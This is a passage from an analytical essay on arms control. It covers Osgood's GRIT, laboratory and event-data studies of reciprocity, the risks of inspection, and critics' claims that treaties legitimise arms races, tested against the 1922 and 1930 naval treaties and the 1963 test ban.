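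The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, explains that Osgood wanted every step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. The example shows why a government might accept small losses. If it makes a one-sided gesture of 5 units before the sequence begins and the other side ignores it, it loses 10. The sequence is worth about 77 to each side, so the gesture is a good bet if it raises the chance that the sequence will start by more than about 13 percentage points. But a government with no intention of cooperating could also accept a loss of 10, so the other side learns little about a government from such a small gesture. A gesture has to risk a large enough loss to be convincing, but not one so large that no defence ministry would permit it.

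### What students did with GRIT

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested GRIT using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) reports an experiment in which 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds against an opponent who secretly followed one of four programmes. In the GRIT programme, the opponent stated a general intention, announced its moves and retaliated to some extent when exploited. In the other three, the opponent made deceitful announcements, silently copied the player's previous move (tit-for-tat), or cooperated half the time.

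GRIT drew the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, the opponent in all four programmes cooperated steadily without announcements, and GRIT's lead disappeared towards the end. Perhaps GRIT only gets people to cooperate sooner, or its effect may fade once the announcements stop. The comparison with tit-for-tat also doesn't separate the effect of GRIT's moves from the effect of explaining them, since only the GRIT player could explain itself.

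A later experiment partly separated them. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), 48 people played 30 rounds. After the tenth, some received a note saying in effect that the opponent would cooperate if they did. Others received one saying that the opponent would cooperate, and that this was how both could get the most points. The rest received nothing. Both notes helped, but the unconditional one helped more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit. This supports Osgood's belief that an unconditional offer makes a better impression than a bargain, although the unconditional note also gave a reason to cooperate and the conditional one did not.

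Other experiments favour a stricter approach. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, describe a 1971 experiment by Wilson in which pairs of male students played against one of four strategies. Plain tit-for-tat drew the most cooperation, followed by a harsher version that punished each offence twice. Two conciliatory versions, which stopped punishing after two or three rounds, did worst, although Wilson had expected them to do best. But these versions lacked GRIT's announcements, so the students may have seen forgiveness as weakness or failed to notice it.

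The case for forgiveness is stronger when players make mistakes. If one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, it retaliates, the other sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Crescenzi and colleagues cite Axelrod and Keohane's view that Soviet-American détente collapsed partly because each government believed the other was exploiting its restraint. In computer tournaments where 1 per cent of moves went wrong by accident, Wu and Axelrod found that a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes did not retaliate did best. At higher error rates, a version that accepted punishment for its own mistakes did better. None of these strategies helps when both players would rather arm together than disarm together, which Downs and colleagues call deadlock.

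A student in these experiments who trusts the wrong opponent loses only a few points. The experiments are useful for showing how people respond to conciliatory words and moves when little is at stake, but predicting a general staff's behaviour from them would be rash.

### What governments did

In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) looked for the same behaviour among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They used three sets of event data, which score governments' public actions towards each other from hostile to cooperative. From these they estimated how far each country's behaviour followed from its own past conduct and from that of the other two. They also examined six cooperative initiatives in detail, from Zhou Enlai's approach at the Bandung conference in 1955 to Gorbachev's nuclear testing moratorium of 1985 and Vladivostok speech of 1986.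 They conclude that reciprocity was real and effective, and that relations improved by "two steps forward, one step back".

Other researchers have found less reciprocity. The review by Crescenzi and colleagues lists four studies of relations among the great powers that found none, alongside others that found it generally or only between some states. In later work, Goldstein found weak reciprocal responses and strong inertia, meaning that governments mostly went on doing what they had been doing and returned less than they received. GRIT could still work under these conditions, because Goldstein also calculated that partial reciprocity works nearly as well as full reciprocity between states that care about the future. But the weak responses suggest that a government trying GRIT should expect to wait, as Osgood advised. A more basic limitation is that the event data measure how friendly governments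 are towards each other, and relations may improve without either side removing any missiles.

Kennedy's moves of June 1963 are the best-known attempt at GRIT. According to the Belfer Center, Kennedy knew Osgood's book. The Diplomat (2014) sets out the order of events. On 10 June, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. The two main Soviet newspapers, with a combined circulation of 10 million, printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America's recording of it. The next day the Soviet Union dropped its objection to an initiative Washington favoured. Khrushchev later matched Kennedy's step, and a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test followed that summer.

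The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who had a gradualist theory of his own, later called these exchanges "the Kennedy experiment". They fit GRIT well, from the public announcement to the Soviet choice of how to respond. But without a comparison case, it is hard to tell how much Kennedy's initiative influenced Khrushchev, who had other reasons to respond. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and the political bargain over Berlin and West Germany was taking shape in the same year. Etzioni saw freezing arsenals as only a stage on the way to abolishing them, but the exchanges of 1963 did not lead to abolition, and both superpowers went on building missiles.

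### Inspection that exposes as well as reassures

Governments seldom agree to limit arms at all, which is odd if small steps can make cooperation safe. The usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a government can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect. They argue that inspections can be dangerous too, because inspectors who visit a base to check that it holds no forbidden missiles also learn how to attack it.

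In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. An agreement is workable only if inspection is good enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement (the security requirement). Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is above 60 per cent. If inspectors can reach that level only by touring bases whose weaknesses would make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection meets both requirements. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

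If inspection posed no danger, the model would allow a deal however great the temptation to cheat, because the state being watched could allow as much inspection as needed. With the danger included, the model predicts an agreement without inspectors where a state can monitor its rival well enough from outside, with satellites or spies. Where a state needs inspectors, the model predicts an agreement if they would learn little else of value, and no agreement if they would learn too much.

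Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. Warships could be limited without inspections because spies could count them. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

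The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but not what share of arming the dilemma caused. Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic quarrels over arms control are bitter mainly because inspection is hard to arrange. Governments caught in deadlock would not want an agreement even if inspection were free and harmless.

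Small initial cuts reduce the amount of inspection needed, but later cuts increase it again. If a modest limit reduces the gain from cheating from 30 to 15, the required chance of detection falls from 60 to about 43 per cent, so lighter inspection is enough. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none. A gradual process may therefore start with steps that satellites can verify and stall when it reaches those that require foreign inspectors inside the weapons stores.

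### The chance of a second step

Supporters of incremental arms control hope that one step makes the next more likely. The worked example cannot confirm this, because it assumes that the gain from cheating is 3 per unit in every round, whatever happened before. A real agreement may change that gain. If the first cut of 25 lowers it to 2.5, perhaps because inspectors are now in place or missile factories have closed, the next cut can be as large as 25 units instead of about 19. If the first cut raises it to 4, perhaps because hidden weapons now count for more or the money saved has gone into something the treaty does not restrict, the next cut can be no larger than 12.5. If both sides foresee that rise, even the first cut of 25 fails, because continuing is then worth 70 and cheating 75, so they would have to start with a cut of about 23.

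The hopeful version has precedents outside the military field. Lockwood and Thomas mention work on trade talks, in which a first round of tariff cuts moves workers into new industries, making it less attractive to go back on the next round. Weapons industries might respond to a treaty in this way, or they might lobby for a replacement programme. Which they do depends on the country, and we cannot determine it from a general model or from the laboratory studies, whose players faced the same game 30 times.

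Schelling thought a record of successful bargains would also help because a government that has met its rival halfway before can propose talks without looking desperate. But in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*, he worried that East and West might find it harder to open negotiations on the final disposition of territory and armaments if they had already settled every minor dispute.

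## How could a limit legitimise the arms race it is meant to restrain?

Schelling feared that small bargains might get in the way of the large one, but Alva Myrdal suspected that the superpowers did not want the large one at all. Myrdal led Sweden's delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973 and published *The Game of Disarmament* in 1976. The title refers to a game that the United States and the Soviet Union play against everyone else, agreeing on half-measures that look like progress while they go on arming. Kirkus Reviews' review of the book quotes her description of SALT I as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race". According to Time's *Prizes*, she came to see the years at the negotiating table as "a kind of occupational therapy" for the delegates.

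Cameron's historical work partly supports this charge. He argues the two governments used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, though he thinks they did so because they feared a less orderly world would bring them into conflict with each other.

Dieter Senghaas explained the same result without a conspiracy. His 1972 book *Aufrüstung durch Rüstungskontrolle* ("arming through arms control") gave the critique its slogan, and the next year he applied the critique to a NATO proposal for mutual and balanced force reductions in Europe (MBFR). *MBFR* (Senghaas, Rittberger and Luber, 1973) describes the arms race as one that each state runs mainly against itself. Laboratories and factories need a new project when the old one ends. Engineers who have designed a weapon start designing another to defeat it, without waiting for an enemy to build one. So many interests favour new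 weapons that removing one changes little, and diplomats can agree only on limits that those interests will accept.

Senghaas and colleagues reviewed about ten years of treaties and found that governments accepted limits when a weapon was becoming obsolete, when the limit covered numbers but not quality, or when the text left a loophole. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 kept nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, where neither superpower had seriously planned to put any, and did not restrict missile submarines. Only the ban on biological weapons counted as real disarmament, and negotiators reached it after dropping chemical weapons, which armed forces valued more, from the talks. They estimated that all these agreements together had almost no effect on the direction of weapons development.

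A gradualist would also expect the easy agreements to come first, so this pattern fits both views. The test is whether later agreements reached weapons that the armed forces wanted to keep.

### Ceilings that match the plan

The most direct way to legitimise an arms race is to write the parties' plans into a treaty. Each government wants to keep its building programme, so the negotiators set a ceiling high enough for both. Officials at home can then defend the programme as allowed by the treaty. They can also warn that a country that stops short of the ceiling will fall behind a rival that builds up to it, so the ceiling becomes a target.

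Senghaas and colleagues point out that SALT I was the first arms control agreement to explicitly allow the parties to modernise the weapons it limited. Either side could replace an old missile with a better one as long as the total stayed the same. They conclude that SALT I sped up the competition in quality. But both superpowers were already working on better missiles, so permission to continue may not have sped them up.

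Suppose a government plans to build 1,000 missiles, signs a treaty with a ceiling of 1,000, and builds 1,000. A ceiling set at the planned level does harm only if the parties would have built fewer weapons without it.

| What would have happened without the treaty | Missiles without it | Missiles with it | Effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme runs as planned | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
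| The legislature cuts the programme | 700 | 1,000 | 300 more |
| The rival's building prompts a larger programme | 1,300 | 1,000 | 300 fewer |

The plan, the ceiling and the final force are identical in all three cases, so a historian who compares only those numbers cannot tell whether the treaty did harm, did good or made no difference. With these figures, the ceiling does harm on average only if a cut at home was more likely than an escalation. To prove the charge, a critic would need evidence that a cut was gaining support before the treaty was signed and that officials used the ceiling to defeat it. Plans for a force larger than the ceiling, or a force that stayed well below it for years, would weaken the critic's case.

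Myrdal (1982) judged ceilings by a different standard, sufficiency. In her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence*, she reported that experts usually put a sufficient deterrent at about 400 intercontinental missiles, and insisted that "when one has sufficient, one does not need more". By that standard, a ceiling of 1,000 approves 600 too many, whatever the parties would have built without it. This is a fair criticism of what the treaty endorses, but it does not show that the treaty caused anyone to build the extra 600.

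### Where the money goes next

A limit on one weapon usually leaves the designers, the factories and the budget in place. Suppose an army spends 60 per cent of its budget on personnel and 40 per cent on equipment and research, and a treaty requires it to cut its troops by a tenth. The cut frees 6 per cent of the budget. If the defence ministry keeps the money, spending on equipment and research can rise from 40 to 46 per cent of the original budget, an increase of 15 per cent.

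Senghaas and colleagues feared that an MBFR agreement on troop numbers would help governments make cuts they needed anyway, and leave them with smaller but more destructive armies. For ten years, rising personnel costs had squeezed the share of the West German military budget that went on weapons and research. Several countries in both alliances, among them Britain, Canada and Romania, were already quietly shrinking their forces to relieve similar pressure. Senghaas and colleagues would have called an agreement genuine only if it cut personnel, weapons purchases and research together.

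Agreements that make real cuts can also divert competition into other weapons. *Arms Control and Arms Race* explains that such cuts expose new gaps between the rivals' forces, and each side may then try to fill them with other weapons. After the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, for example, the parties shifted money and attention to aircraft carriers. Senghaas and colleagues give a similar example from the 1963 test ban, which still allowed underground tests. The nuclear powers went on to conduct more tests underground than they had previously conducted in all environments.

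If a treaty diverts competition, spending on the unrestricted weapons should rise faster after the treaty is signed than it did before. The claim is doubtful if spending was already rising just as fast, or if the total military budget fell by about as much as the treaty saved. Diversion is not always harmful. A treaty that moved money from silo-based to submarine-based missiles would save nothing, but by the stability theorists' standard it would make a first strike less tempting.

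### Weapons bought for the sake of a treaty

Negotiations can create demand for weapons, as Schelling complained in the case of the MX missile. A government that expects talks wants something to trade, so it orders a missile it might otherwise have done without. While the talks drag on, contractors set up a factory and hire workers, military planners include the missile in their war plans, and its supporters become unwilling to give it up.

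Suppose a government orders 100 new missiles and offers to cancel them if its rival scraps 100 old ones. If the trade succeeds, the two sides have 100 fewer missiles than before. If it fails, they have 100 more, or 200 more if the rival matches the order. Ordering the missiles therefore reduces the expected total only if the trade has a better than even chance of success, or better than two in three if the rival would respond to a failed trade by matching the order. A government that orders a weapon as a bargaining chip needs to be quite confident that the trade will succeed.

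A clear case of this mechanism would be a weapon that officials justified to the legislature as leverage in arms talks and kept after the talks ended. The INF Treaty of 1987 is a counter-example, because it eliminated American missiles that NATO had decided to deploy while offering to negotiate over them.

Governments may also have to buy weapons at the end of the process, to win votes for ratification. The American constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so a minority of sceptics can demand concessions, often a new weapons programme. In *Who's in, who's out?*, the international politics scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka (2012) describe $85 billion for modernising the American nuclear arsenal as what the Obama administration gave in return for the Senate's approval of the 2010 New START treaty.

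The treaty is to blame for such spending only if the government would not have spent the money without it. Correspondence in which senators asked for programmes that earlier budgets had left out would support the charge. If the old weapons were wearing out and the government would have replaced them anyway, the senators traded their votes for spending that the treaty did not cause.

### Treaties as an alibi

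A modest treaty may also weaken campaigns for a stronger one. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council (IKV), which worked with about 300 local groups, argued this in a 1972 paper, later published in German alongside the study by Senghaas and colleagues. The council considered the limits reached by then insignificant compared with the acceleration of the arms race, and warned that they could blind people to the danger and become an excuse for not acting against the system of deterrence itself. Senghaas and colleagues suggest that this might happen because the talks make headlines for years while weapons programmes advance with much less publicity.

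How much this matters depends on how far a treaty lowers the chance of a better one. Suppose a modest treaty removes 100 weapons, and a later one might remove another 600. If signing the modest treaty lowers the chance of the later one from 30 to 20 per cent, the expected reduction from the later treaty falls by 60 weapons, so the modest treaty is still worth having. If the chance drops to 10 per cent, the expected reduction falls by 120, and the modest treaty does more harm than good. A critic therefore has to show a fairly large effect on campaigners or governments, not just that some people lost interest.

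If treaties breed complacency, campaign membership, donations and press coverage should fall faster after a signature than they were already falling. Dutch interest in the bomb peaked in the early 1960s and then declined, which would fit a calming effect from the 1963 test ban. But the IKV thought people had turned to other problems, first the tensions between rich and poor and between white and non-white peoples, and then the environment. Any complacency SALT I produced also wore off within a decade. In 1982 Myrdal described a mighty protest movement, particularly strong in the Netherlands, Norway, West Germany and the United States.

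### Responsible owners

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only states that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 to have nuclear weapons, and it sets no deadline for the disarmament talks they promised. In 1986 the American scholar and former official Joseph Nye argued that this inequality could be morally acceptable if the nuclear states met conditions such as keeping the weapons for self-defence, taking special care to reduce the risk of using them, and coming to rely on them less. On this argument, a modest arms control agreement is evidence of good conduct that justifies keeping the rest of the arsenal.

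Craig and Ruzicka describe the institutions that grew up around this idea in *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013). During the Cold War, Western research institutes and campaign groups could not disarm the superpowers, so they turned to what seemed achievable. They discouraged small states from building a bomb and supported modest treaties between the large ones. Their money came from Western governments and from foundations close to them. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal in 1995, after the Cold War had ended, the non-nuclear states could have renewed it for a limited period or refused to renew it until the nuclear powers began to disarm. Leading experts argued for an indefinite extension, and the conference agreed, so the non-nuclear states could no longer press for disarmament by threatening to withhold renewal.

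According to Craig and Ruzicka, this outcome helped to make nuclear weapons permanent. Western publics learned to see the nuclear danger in other countries' bombs, and governments gained a respectable argument for the sanctions on Iraq and the invasion of 2003. More radical ideas lost funding and influence. Craig and Ruzicka see a world government as the only lasting solution. They reject faster step-by-step disarmament because they expect it to stall near zero, where a few hidden missiles would be decisive.

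Neil Cooper's "Putting Disarmament Back in the Frame" (2006) described arms limitation after the Cold War as a lopsided system that restrained weaker states and protected Western military superiority. Kjølv Egeland thinks the phrase "nuclear order" makes an arrangement that suits the nuclear powers sound like a benefit to everyone. Nick Ritchie, who also criticises the idea, argues that those powers preserve the order by winning consent as well as by using their strength.

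If the treaty makes its nuclear members respectable, their officials should cite it as giving them a right to their weapons, and other governments should gradually stop objecting. The objections have not stopped. The 1980 review conference failed to adopt a final declaration because its members disagreed about disarmament. In 2010 Brazil's foreign minister called the treaty "an expression of the imbalances of the international system". Without the treaty's disarmament clause, such critics would have no promise to hold the nuclear powers to, though the clause gives them no way to enforce it.

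The argument about funding is harder to assess. Craig and Ruzicka show who paid the institutes and infer that the money shaped the advice the institutes gave in 1995. But an institute that sincerely expected more countries to build the bomb if the treaty lapsed would have given the same advice. Craig and Ruzicka also predict that the nuclear powers' hypocrisy will eventually drive more states to arm, but they concede that the slow spread of nuclear weapons so far supports their opponents' view.

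### Critics who want fewer limits

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, thought arms control was bound to fail, for reasons that partly overlapped with Senghaas's. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that rivals need arms control because they might fight, but that the hostility that might make them fight also prevents them from agreeing on anything important. *Arms Control and Arms Race* reports a more general version of this criticism, that agreements come most easily when relations are calm or when both sides consider the weapons useless. The large cuts of START I, for instance, came only after the Cold War had ended.

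Gray and Senghaas would agree that governments tend to give up in treaties what they do not need. Senghaas concluded that reformers should cut the military establishment at home, whereas Gray concluded that a threatened country should buy the weapons its strategy requires and not expect a treaty to protect it. Critics on Gray's side also complain that treaties benefit countries that cheat. New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control* makes this complaint about the INF Treaty, which Russia violated for most of a decade while using it to constrain the United States and NATO.

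The two groups of critics cannot both be right about the same limit on the same country. If the INF Treaty kept the United States from deploying missiles it wanted, it was not a permissive ceiling for the United States. A hawk's complaint that a treaty constrains his country is evidence that the treaty restrains something. However, a treaty can be permissive for one party and restrictive for the other. The ABM Treaty may have been, at least in the short run, since Congress was not ready to pay for a large American missile defence anyway.

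Gray's paradox is most convincing when rivals are either determined to fight or already reconciled. Defenders of arms control concede that relying on it with an irredeemably aggressive state is folly, but argue that governments often do not know whether they face such a state and that negotiating is one way to find out.

### Can a treaty with no effect do harm?

Senghaas and colleagues argue that treaties have had almost no effect on weapons development but still help governments to arm. They explain this by pointing to disputes inside governments. Officials who want fewer soldiers and more advanced weapons may lose to rival services and their suppliers, but win once an international agreement calls for fewer soldiers. The treaty does not change the long-run trend in weapons, but it helps the officials who want to speed that trend up. Budget records could confirm this if they showed these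 officials citing a treaty to overcome resistance that had stopped them before.

If an agreement on troop numbers suited the military planners on both sides, it should have been easy to reach, and Senghaas and colleagues expected one unless events outside Europe got in the way. But the MBFR talks began in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without a treaty. The study had warned that East and West did not agree on what a balanced reduction was, so the failure does not refute its whole account. But it suggests that governments cared more about their rival's strength than they would have if each state were racing against itself.

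Gerhard Wettig (1973), a West German specialist on Soviet policy, had made a similar point about motives in *MBFR*, a reply to Senghaas and colleagues published three months after their study. He reported that Moscow had little interest in the Western proposal and seemed to prefer to leave the military balance open, in the hope that NATO's internal difficulties would shift it. He objected that Senghaas and colleagues judged what future treaties could achieve by the results of past ones. Wettig also asked what would happen to a country's independence if it cut its forces alone, as they recommended, and its neighbours did not follow.

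### What a weak treaty leaves behind

Defenders of partial limits argue that an agreement can be useful even if its ceiling removes no weapons. According to the New York Review of Books, the superpowers agreed in principle in SALT I not to interfere with each other's intelligence technology, including the satellites that located missiles, bombers and submarines in port. Protecting that technology could do more good than the ceiling. In the Richardson example, reliable counts alone made both countries stop building at 250 weapons.

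However, defenders of SALT I, like its critics, have to show what would have happened without it. The satellites were already in orbit in 1972, and by the same account Soviet strategists had accepted that total secrecy could no longer work. SALT I deserves credit only for preventing interference with the satellites that would otherwise have taken place.

Defenders also expect negotiators to learn about each other, drop exaggerated ideas of the enemy and build later cuts on earlier agreements. If they are right, later treaties should restrict weapons that earlier ones avoided. A long series of treaties that kept leaving out the same valuable weapons would support Senghaas's argument.

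In her Nobel lecture, Myrdal agreed with those who saw a freeze on all sorts of weapons systems as a first step in a realistic disarmament policy. A freeze caps weapons at their existing level, so in 1982 it would have left both superpowers with far more than 400 missiles. But because it covered every kind of weapon, it would have left them less room than SALT I did to shift their competition to weapons outside the agreement.

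Many Christians had accepted nuclear deterrence temporarily, as a period of grace in which governments could build a better kind of peace. The IKV replied that anyone who argues this way has to say when the period ends, and in 1972 many of its members thought it was nearly over. Supporters of a partial limit could meet the same demand by saying in advance what a second limit should restrict and when it should come. If the date passed without that limit, they would have to count it as evidence against their case.

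## Did the treaties from 1922 to 1979 slow the competition or redirect it?

The five signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 (Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy) agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and expected to meet again before the ten years ended. The critics' charges are easiest to check against this treaty because historians know what the three leading navies planned to build. For the nuclear agreements of 1963 to 1979, historians know the American plans fairly well but the Soviet plans poorly.

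### Battleships

*The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) collects essays on how the treaty came about and what it did. After the First World War, Britain stopped work on three huge warships of the Hood class, hoping that the United States would slow its own programme in return. This was much the kind of first move that Osgood later recommended, but the Americans kept building towards the sixteen capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers) in their 1916 programme. Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. By early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to compete with both countries.

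Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference that November by naming the ships that each navy should scrap. Under his proposal, the United States would give up 845,740 tons of capital ships, Britain 583,375 and Japan 448,928 (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). Fifteen of the American ships were still under construction and had already cost more than $330 million. The final treaty differed in some details. For example, Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship *Mutsu*, so Britain and the United States completed extra ships to match. But the treaty kept Hughes's main idea, a halt to building and a fixed ratio of 5:5:3 between the American, British and Japanese battle fleets.

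The treaty's ceiling was strict. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the US Navy, had wanted 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes's plan allowed about half as much. The treaty also does not fit the pattern that Senghaas and his colleagues found in the 1960s, when governments gave up obsolete weapons and protected promising ones. In 1922 the navies kept many ships of older design and gave up most of their new ones, which dismayed admirals who wanted to apply the lessons of the war.

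The three navies might not have finished the new ships even without a treaty. Bruce Berkowitz, an arms control analyst, thinks domestic politics ruled out heavy naval spending anyway, so the treaty may have been irrelevant. Some evidence from American politics supports him. Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes how Senator William Borah tried to cut the navy's funding and how a congressional resolution pushed President Harding into calling the conference.

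The naval historian John H. Maurer (not the Maurer who wrote on the purposes of arms control) disagrees. In his chapter for Goldstein and Maurer, he argues that the most likely alternative was a "managed build-up", an agreement that let everyone keep building, as SALT I did fifty years later. The General Board insisted on finishing the 1916 ships. Britain's First Sea Lord expected any American government to finish them, and the British cabinet was resigned to building at least eight capital ships in reply. Harding had also planned for failure. He thought Congress would have to support him in a race if the other powers refused a generous offer. Berkowitz's argument is the weaker of the two because it depends on Congress remaining unwilling to spend even after such a refusal.

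### The treaty cruiser

Hughes had also proposed limiting the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers to 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. The conference could not agree on these limits, partly because France refused. It limited only the individual cruiser, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies soon built up to this maximum, and the type became known as the treaty cruiser.

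| Cruisers with 8-inch guns | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or planned in 1927 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Planned before the London treaty of 1930 | 18 | 23 | more than 12 |
| Allowed by the London treaty | 15 | 18 | 12 |

The figures for 1927 are from Braisted, and those for 1930 are from an answer the First Lord of the Admiralty gave to Parliament, printed in Hansard (1930).

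Some of this growth was diverted competition. Japan and France built cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets, and John H. Maurer accepts that the 1922 treaty encouraged the building of large cruisers. But the biggest increase, from 8 American ships to 23, came after the 1927 Geneva conference failed to limit cruisers. Britain said it needed at least 70 cruisers of all sizes to patrol its trade routes. Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate, believed British officials had misled him beforehand and wrote that he was "entirely outraged". The failed talks probably did more to expand the American cruiser programme than the treaty had.

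Tonnage gives a rough measure of how much new building offset the treaty's cuts. Hughes had offered to scrap 618,000 tons of new American capital ships. The navy kept two of them, which leaves about 550,000 tons. It built twenty-three treaty cruisers, totalling 230,000 tons, and finished two of the battle cruisers as aircraft carriers of about 33,000 tons each, which the treaty allowed. Even if the treaty caused all of this building, the new ships replaced only a little over half of the tonnage given up. But the carriers mattered more than their tonnage suggests. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, point out that the navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances but hardly used their carrier allowances, so the treaty encouraged them to build the ships that dominated the next war.

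Under the London treaty, Britain gave up three planned heavy cruisers, the Americans gave up five, and all three navies put off new battleships until after 1936. This second agreement limited weapons that the first had left alone and that admirals badly wanted, as supporters of step-by-step limits would predict.

The 1930 London treaty was the last step that the United States, Britain and Japan took together. In 1922 Kanji Kato, a Japanese admiral, had sworn that war with America began on the day Japan accepted the lower ratio. Prime Minister Hamaguchi overrode Kato to accept the London terms in 1930, and a gunman shot Hamaguchi later that year. Over the following years Kato's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. Ambassador Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador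 (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratios. In January 1936 Japan's delegates walked out of another conference in London.

Japan could not have matched American shipbuilding in any case, but the treaty put its inferiority in writing. Dingman writes that by 1936 the ratios had become measures of status as well as safety. In the terms of Richardson's model, the treaty limited the arsenals but may have increased Japan's grievance. It is hard to say how much that grievance explains Japan's break with the treaty system, because Japan had also invaded Manchuria, and governments that had once cut warships to save money were now building them to revive their economies.

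Critics who wanted fewer limits argue instead that the naval treaties left Britain and the United States slow to rearm in the 1930s. If they are right, the treaties restrained the wrong countries for too long, a serious charge but the opposite of Myrdal's.

### Nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground as often as they liked.

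| Years | American tests | Soviet tests | Both, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 188 | 82 | 34 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | 106 | 138 | 122 |
| 1964–75 | 433 | 214 | 54 |

The zeros come from the unwritten moratorium that was in force when Schelling wrote his 1960 essay. It stopped every kind of test but lasted less than three years. Because a rush of tests followed, the treaty's apparent effect depends on the period used for comparison. Testing after the treaty was more than 50% lower than in 1961–62 but more than 50% higher than in 1951–58. The two countries averaged 43 tests a year over the whole of 1951–62 and somewhat more after the treaty, so it is fair to say that the treaty did not reduce testing.

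Fallout declined after the treaty. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from test fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. By the end of the century it had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years, but on a much smaller scale. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, calls the treaty a public health success but also concludes that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

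The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, attached conditions to their support for the treaty. In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, written a week after the signing, they asked for enough underground testing to ensure continued progress in nuclear technology. They also feared that the treaty would lead the United States and its allies to relax, so they wanted ratification to come with clear evidence of intent to improve Western forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* describes the four "safeguards" they required. The government was to run an aggressive test programme, maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and get better at detecting other countries' tests.

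During the ratification debate recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a senator reassured colleagues that the administration would keep its nuclear superiority through "intensive underground testing programs".

This documented promise of more weapons work in return for a treaty is close to the evidence a critic needs, but it does not prove that the treaty caused the tests. The United States had carried out 96 tests in 1962, many of them underground, and its laboratories would hardly have stopped on their own. It is also unclear whether the Senate needed so much persuading. It approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two thirds, which could mean that the safeguards were unnecessary or that they worked.

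Critics most regret that governments did not sign a ban on all tests. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes a major effort to negotiate one under Eisenhower and Kennedy. The talks stalled over inspection. By early 1963 Washington wanted seven visits a year to Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, and Moscow would accept two or three. Countries could detect each other's atmospheric tests from outside, so the partial ban covered roughly what Coe and Vaynman's model predicts suspicious rivals can agree on.

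The dispute over inspection had blocked a complete test ban before governments settled for a partial one, so it is doubtful that the partial ban used up the political will for a complete one. If it did, it may have done more harm than good. Fallout had alarmed the public, and once it declined, governments had less reason to keep pursuing a complete ban. The superpowers next limited testing in 1974, when they agreed to keep underground explosions below 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

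The 1963 treaty did hinder some weapons work. The Soviet Union had set off a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, and nobody could test a bomb that large underground. Designers of missile defences could also no longer test how nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere affect radar. But underground tests were adequate for ordinary warheads.

### Launchers and warheads

Hedley Bull wrote in 1973 that the naval treaties' limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines. He warned that SALT might have a similar effect if it limited only intercontinental weapons.

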